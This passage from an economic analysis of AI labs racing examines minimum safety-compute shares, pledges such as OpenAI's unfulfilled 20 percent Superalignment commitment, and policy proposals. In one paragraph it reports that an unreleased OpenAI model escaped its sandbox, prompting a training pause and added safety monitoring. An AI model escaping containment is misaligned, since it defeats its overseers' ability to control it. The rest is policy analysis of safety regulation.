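The 5 percent figure from the prize example gives a rough test for choosing between the first two rows. If the expected prize doubled tomorrow, could the developer get 5 percent more of the resource within the period than it otherwise would? Chips already on order don't count, since they will arrive whatever the prize is. A leading lab probably couldn't get that much extra compute within a few weeks, but it probably could within a year, because it can rent a data centre that is already running, as Anthropic did from xAI. A small lab that lives on an annual grant may have to wait for the next one, so it is reasonable to treat its money as fixed for the whole year.

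## Judging rules that reserve part of the budget for safety

A minimum safety share requires every lab to spend at least a given fraction of its budget on safety. In the baseline case, with R = 5 and d = 0, the two labs already choose 40 percent, so a minimum of 25 percent would change nothing. A minimum of 60 percent makes each lab spend 3 units on safety and 2 on capability. In the table, the prize is worth 1.

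| | Lab 1's expected prize | Lab 2's expected prize | Safe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.333 | 0.333 | 67% |
| Only lab 1 spends 60% on safety | 0.310 | 0.401 | 71% |
| Both spend 60% on safety | 0.375 | 0.375 | 75% |

Both labs gain from the common rule, because each still wins half the time and the winner is more likely to collect the prize. The result hardly changes when the labs choose how much to spend. At the price of 1/18 per unit used earlier, two labs that must put 60 percent of whatever they buy into safety buy 5.06 units in total instead of 5, and the probability of a safe outcome is again 75 percent.

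When a budget has only two uses, a safety minimum also caps capability, so the labs can't spend the gain on racing as they did when safety became cheaper. The cap matters most when capability makes safety harder. At θ = 1, the labs start with a safety share of 67 percent, and a rule that moves one more unit of each budget to safety raises the safe probability from 67 to 87 percent. At θ = 0, the same move raises it only from 67 to 75 percent.

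### Why a pledge by one lab is hard to keep

If lab 1 adopts the 60 percent share alone, lab 2 faces a weaker rival and raises its own safety spending from 2 to 2.17 units. But lab 1's chance of winning falls to 41 percent, and its expected prize falls by 7 percent. As the earlier example of commitment showed, a lab that cared only about its own expected prize would promise barely more safety than it would choose anyway.

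Lab 1 is more tempted to cheat once it has made the promise. If it secretly went back to its best reply, its expected prize would rise from 0.310 to 0.343. The problem remains even if lab 2 makes a matching promise, since either lab could then raise its expected prize from 0.375 to 0.401 by cheating while the other kept its word.

A fine worth more than 2.6 percent of the prize would deter cheating if an auditor always caught it. If the auditor caught only half of all cheats, the fine would have to be twice as large. Labs that expected to race repeatedly might not need a fine. A lab that cheated would gain 2.6 percent of the prize once, but if the pledge then collapsed, the lab would lose 4.2 percent in every later race. A lab would do better to keep the pledge if the chance of another race were always above about 39 percent. The prospect of later races is little help when a single race decides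 who leads for good, the case that worries most people who build these models.

### Three racing labs and a 25 percent minimum

Unlike labs in the basic model, labs with customers can get around a safety minimum by moving chips from serving customers to both safety and capability. Gan shows how much this could matter in the model of three labs competing for a commercial prize. In that model, a common rule on capability research lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

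Gan then raises every lab's safety share from the usual 5 percent while leaving capability research free:

| Rule for all three labs | Capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% safety | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 10% safety | 59% | 17 months | 67.5% |
| 25% safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| 25% safety, research held at 50% | 50% | 18 months | 46% |
| 25% safety, at least 70% for customers | 5% | 33 months | 12% |
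| 25% safety, research coordinated | under 2% | 40 to 50 months | 4.1% |

Gan reports the risks for the first three rows and the last. The other two risks, and the periods for all the rules above 5 percent, follow from Gan's equations and published results.

Requiring labs to use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety makes the race faster, just as more productive safety research did. The labs increase capability research until it uses all the remaining compute. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen by 29 percentage points, to 46 percent. The faster race cancels about 8 points of that reduction.

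The rest of the gap, from 46 percent down to 4.1 percent, comes from slower research. Under Gan's learning rule, five times as much safety compute speeds up learning by only 62 percent. Sixteen months at that rate cuts the danger at the end of the period to about a ninth of what it would be with no safety learning. Sixty-nine months at the ordinary rate cuts it to less than a three-hundredth. In this model, safety research benefits far more from extra time than from extra compute, and a minimum share adds only compute.

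The fifth row shows a rule that also protects customers' compute. The rule leaves only 5 percent for capability research, so the labs can't speed up, and it achieves most of what full coordination would. A plain safety minimum is therefore weak in large part because it leaves customers' compute unprotected.

As with a compute cap, Gan's model probably exaggerates the speedup, because its labs lose nothing by turning customers away. Gan also notes that a lab in the model would move all its customers' compute to safety if it could choose its own safety share, so the model has to fix that share from outside.

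The figures also depend on the illustrative scenario described earlier and on the strength of the contest, which Gan chose so that racing labs would put exactly 50 percent into capability research. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, and the contest stayed equally sensitive to speed, then even with no rule the labs would put only 8.4 percent into capability research and face a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. If racing carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, coordination would lower it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff took less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest would make the labs settle on 50 percent.

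The finding that a common rule lowers risk more than one lab's restraint depends less on these numbers. If one of the three labs cuts capability research to 5 percent, its rivals cut theirs only to 44 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 65 percent. It would fall to 40 percent if all three made the same cut. Across the cuts Gan tried, one lab acting alone achieves 27 to 30 percent of the reduction that all three would, slightly less than its one-third share. In the two-lab example above, one lab achieves a little over half.

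### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent

The best-known pledge of this kind dates from July 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. Sources familiar with the team's work said it never received what OpenAI had promised (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Quartz, summarising that report, adds that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

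The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024) cites a report that OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded it into broader research. OpenAI has since said the commitment always covered safety work across the company, and that the company still upholds it. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't published how much compute all its safety work received.

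The pledge had a second weakness that would have mattered even if OpenAI had kept it fully. It covered a share of the compute secured by mid-2023, and the company's total has grown a great deal since. If the compute secured by then was about equal to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2023, 20 percent of it was roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, that amount was about 1.2 percent of OpenAI's compute. A pledge meant to keep up with capability has to refer to current compute and state which work counts.

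OpenAI moved resources towards safety in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts. OpenAI also said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its use of compute, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If that is 20 percent on top of the work being monitored, monitoring takes one-sixth of the combined total. Anthropic saw no need to pause. The episode suggests that a lab will sometimes slow down alone after a frightening incident of its own, but it gives no evidence that a rival will follow.

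The next month, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race in the model, because each lab would gain as much as before from going faster. It could still lower the risk by getting labs to do more or better safety work, up to the limits in the table.

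### From a third of research budgets to 25 percent of compute

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. If compute is the budget, this is close to the later proposals for 25 percent of compute. For example, if research takes 73 percent of a lab's compute, a third of its research compute is about 24 percent of the total. Either proposal would be a very large change for a lab like Anthropic, which put about 6 percent of its research compute into safety in the week for which it disclosed figures.

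The AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026 that the US government require labs to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. A lab could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. This combination, shown in the fifth row of the table above, leaves at most 5 percent that a lab could openly spend on capability. The customer minimum also has a loophole, since an outside company could use a lab's models to generate training data and sell it back to the lab. The proposal would therefore bar labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

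The group doesn't think fixed shares are the best policy. A constant share adds most of its extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak, but the group thinks time late in the takeoff is worth more, because the danger is greater and smarter AI systems can help with safety. It would rather have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and have the government cap it. But it thinks this system would take longer to prepare than fixed shares and would be easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse. A fixed share of compute also has the advantage that an auditor can count it.

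A smaller proposal comes from ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026. Companies would commit 25 percent of compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of an attack the post discusses, scored 169. ptd estimates that AI that outperforms top human experts would score about 210, so the commitment would take effect only shortly before such AI exists.

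Safety accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost of many nuclear plants, and ptd chose 25 percent by analogy, as the midpoint of that range. The analogy is weak support for a particular number, since it doesn't show how much danger another chip would remove from an AI system. ptd concedes that the commitment isn't enough, but argues that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent for stronger rules. The precedent could be useful, but Gan's table gives a reason to worry about this version. A safety minimum without any limit on capability research lets labs race faster at the stage that carries most of the danger in the model.

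The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, prefers a conditional rule with no fixed percentage. The government would first specify thresholds at which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to safety work or customer applications. IFP also wants any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. In the basic model, a common minimum meets this condition, but a pledge by one lab does not, because the careful lab's expected prize falls to 0.310 and its rival's rises to 0.401.

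### Relabelled work and work with two uses

The most obvious objection is that labs would label capability research as safety research. In the basic model with the 60 percent minimum, each lab would still prefer to spend only 2 units on safety. If each could pass off half a unit of capability work as safety, it would, and the probability of safety would be 71 percent instead of 75. If each could pass off a whole unit, the rule would have no effect.

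Audits can limit this, within the error rates discussed earlier. The AI Futures Project instead proposes requiring labs to publish the code and results of everything they run on their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A lab that hid capability research there would supply all the compute for it but share the benefit with all its competitors. In a race where only relative capability matters, such research would give the lab no lead, so it would have little reason to cheat.

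Gan finds that if every lab published all its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. The AI Futures Project's rule covers far less, so labs can still compete using the research they keep private.

Publication can also make a lab's safety experiments less informative about the systems it uses, because the lab may leave out its best algorithms for fear of leaking them. The AI Futures Project would let labs withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. It would also start with a minimum safety share of only 5 percent, low enough to be harmless even if labs used all of it for capability, and raise it towards 25 percent once the system seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress.

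Honest safety work that also advances capability is harder to deal with because it doesn't break the rule. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25 percent of compute on safety advances capability as much as spending another 5 percent on capability directly. Under the group's combined minimums, that would double each lab's effective capability research from 5 to 10 percent of its compute. In Gan's equations, the takeoff period would then last 28 months instead of 33, and the chance of catastrophe would be 19 percent instead of 12, still far below 75 percent.

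The same spillover makes a minimum less useful in the basic model at θ = 1. Without the spillover, an 80 percent minimum raises the safe probability from 67 to 80 percent. If a fifth of each unit of safety spending also counts as capability, the labs choose a safety share of 79 percent without a minimum, because safety spending reduces their chance of winning by less. But their systems are also more capable and so harder to make safe, and the safe probability is 68 percent. The 80 percent minimum would raise it by about 1 percentage point. A high safety share is therefore weak evidence of restraint when safety work also adds to capability.

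Spillover from safety work to capability also affects when a regulator should fix a rule. In Gan's model of a single regulated lab, the regulator loses little by fixing constant shares before knowing how productive safety research will be, unless safety work also advances capability. A regulator that expects large spillovers would therefore have more reason to keep the minimum adjustable. The AI Futures Project proposes adjusting the required shares in response to the measured capability of labs' internal models.

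### Rivals outside the rule

A government can impose a minimum on its own labs, but a foreign lab can ignore it. To see how much this matters, add a foreign lab to the basic model, so that three labs each have 5 units, with θ = 0 and d = 0. The two domestic labs must follow the minimum and the foreign lab does as it likes:

| Domestic minimum | Foreign lab's chance of winning | Chance of a safe domestic win | Safe probability |
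|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 43% | 64% |
| 60% | 44% | 42% | 71% |
| 80% | 59% | 33% | 73% |

The 60 percent minimum raises the foreign lab's chance of winning, as critics would expect. But it barely changes the chance that a domestic lab wins with a safe system, because the domestic labs' systems become safer at almost the same rate as their chance of winning falls. The rule also makes the race as a whole safer. If the foreign lab kept its capability spending unchanged, the rule would make the race more dangerous only if that lab's system were safe less than about 9 percent of the time.

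An 80 percent minimum is a much worse trade-off for a government that cares who wins. The probability of a safe outcome rises by only about 2 more points, while the chance of a safe domestic win falls by 9. These results also depend on the proportional contest. If the bigger spender always won, the foreign lab would win even with the 60 percent minimum.

The AI Futures Project answers the objection about China by arguing that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and worse algorithms and models to steal. If a foreign lab's capability comes partly from domestic labs, the table overstates how far it would pull ahead. The group still accepts that a rival limits what one country can do. Under its preferred system, the government would first set the permitted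 risk at the level the United States could achieve alone, then lower it if China adopted similar rules or raise it if China sped up.

### When a weak minimum makes a product less safe

The minimums discussed so far either improve safety or have no effect. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a minimum can reduce safety. In their model, one firm, the generalist, develops a general-purpose AI model, and a second firm, the specialist, then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

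In the simplest version, the firms improve only safety. Revenue equals the final safety level, and the firms split it equally. Raising safety costs a firm the square of the increase. Without regulation, the generalist raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the specialist then raises it to 0.50. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.38, below the 0.50 the firms were already achieving. The generalist can stop investing in safety, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.38 to sell anything. Safety then falls to 0.38, and the generalist spends nothing and earns 0.19, slightly more than before. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has the same effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that in any game of this simple kind, some weak minimum on the specialist will backfire whenever both firms get part of the revenue.

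They also find that minimums on both firms can help everyone. If the generalist must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Each firm wanted the other to invest more but could not trust it to do so, and the rule requires both to invest. The two racing labs gain from a common 60 percent minimum for much the same reason.

In this model, unlike under a fixed budget, each extra step of safety costs more than the last, and a firm can spend as much or as little as it likes. When the generalist stops investing in safety, it keeps the savings as profit. The fuller version of the model adds performance, whose cost can depend on how much safety a firm adds at the same time, but safety and performance still don't have to share a fixed total. A lab with x + s = R would put the savings into capability, so a rule that backfires could make the product more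 powerful as well as less safe.

The backfiring happens because one firm moves before the other and because one firm's safety work can replace the other's. In the basic model, the labs build separate systems and choose at the same time, so a minimum below 40 percent has no effect. A weak minimum can even help if the least careful lab determines the risk for everyone. Any common level of safety spending from 0 to 2 units can then be an equilibrium, and a minimum of 1.5 units, or 30 percent of the budget, would rule out the worst of these and guarantee at least a 60 percent probability of a safe outcome. But the danger that Laufer and colleagues describe remains wherever labs sell models to other companies that adapt them. A regulator can reduce it by setting a minimum for the lab as well as for its customers.
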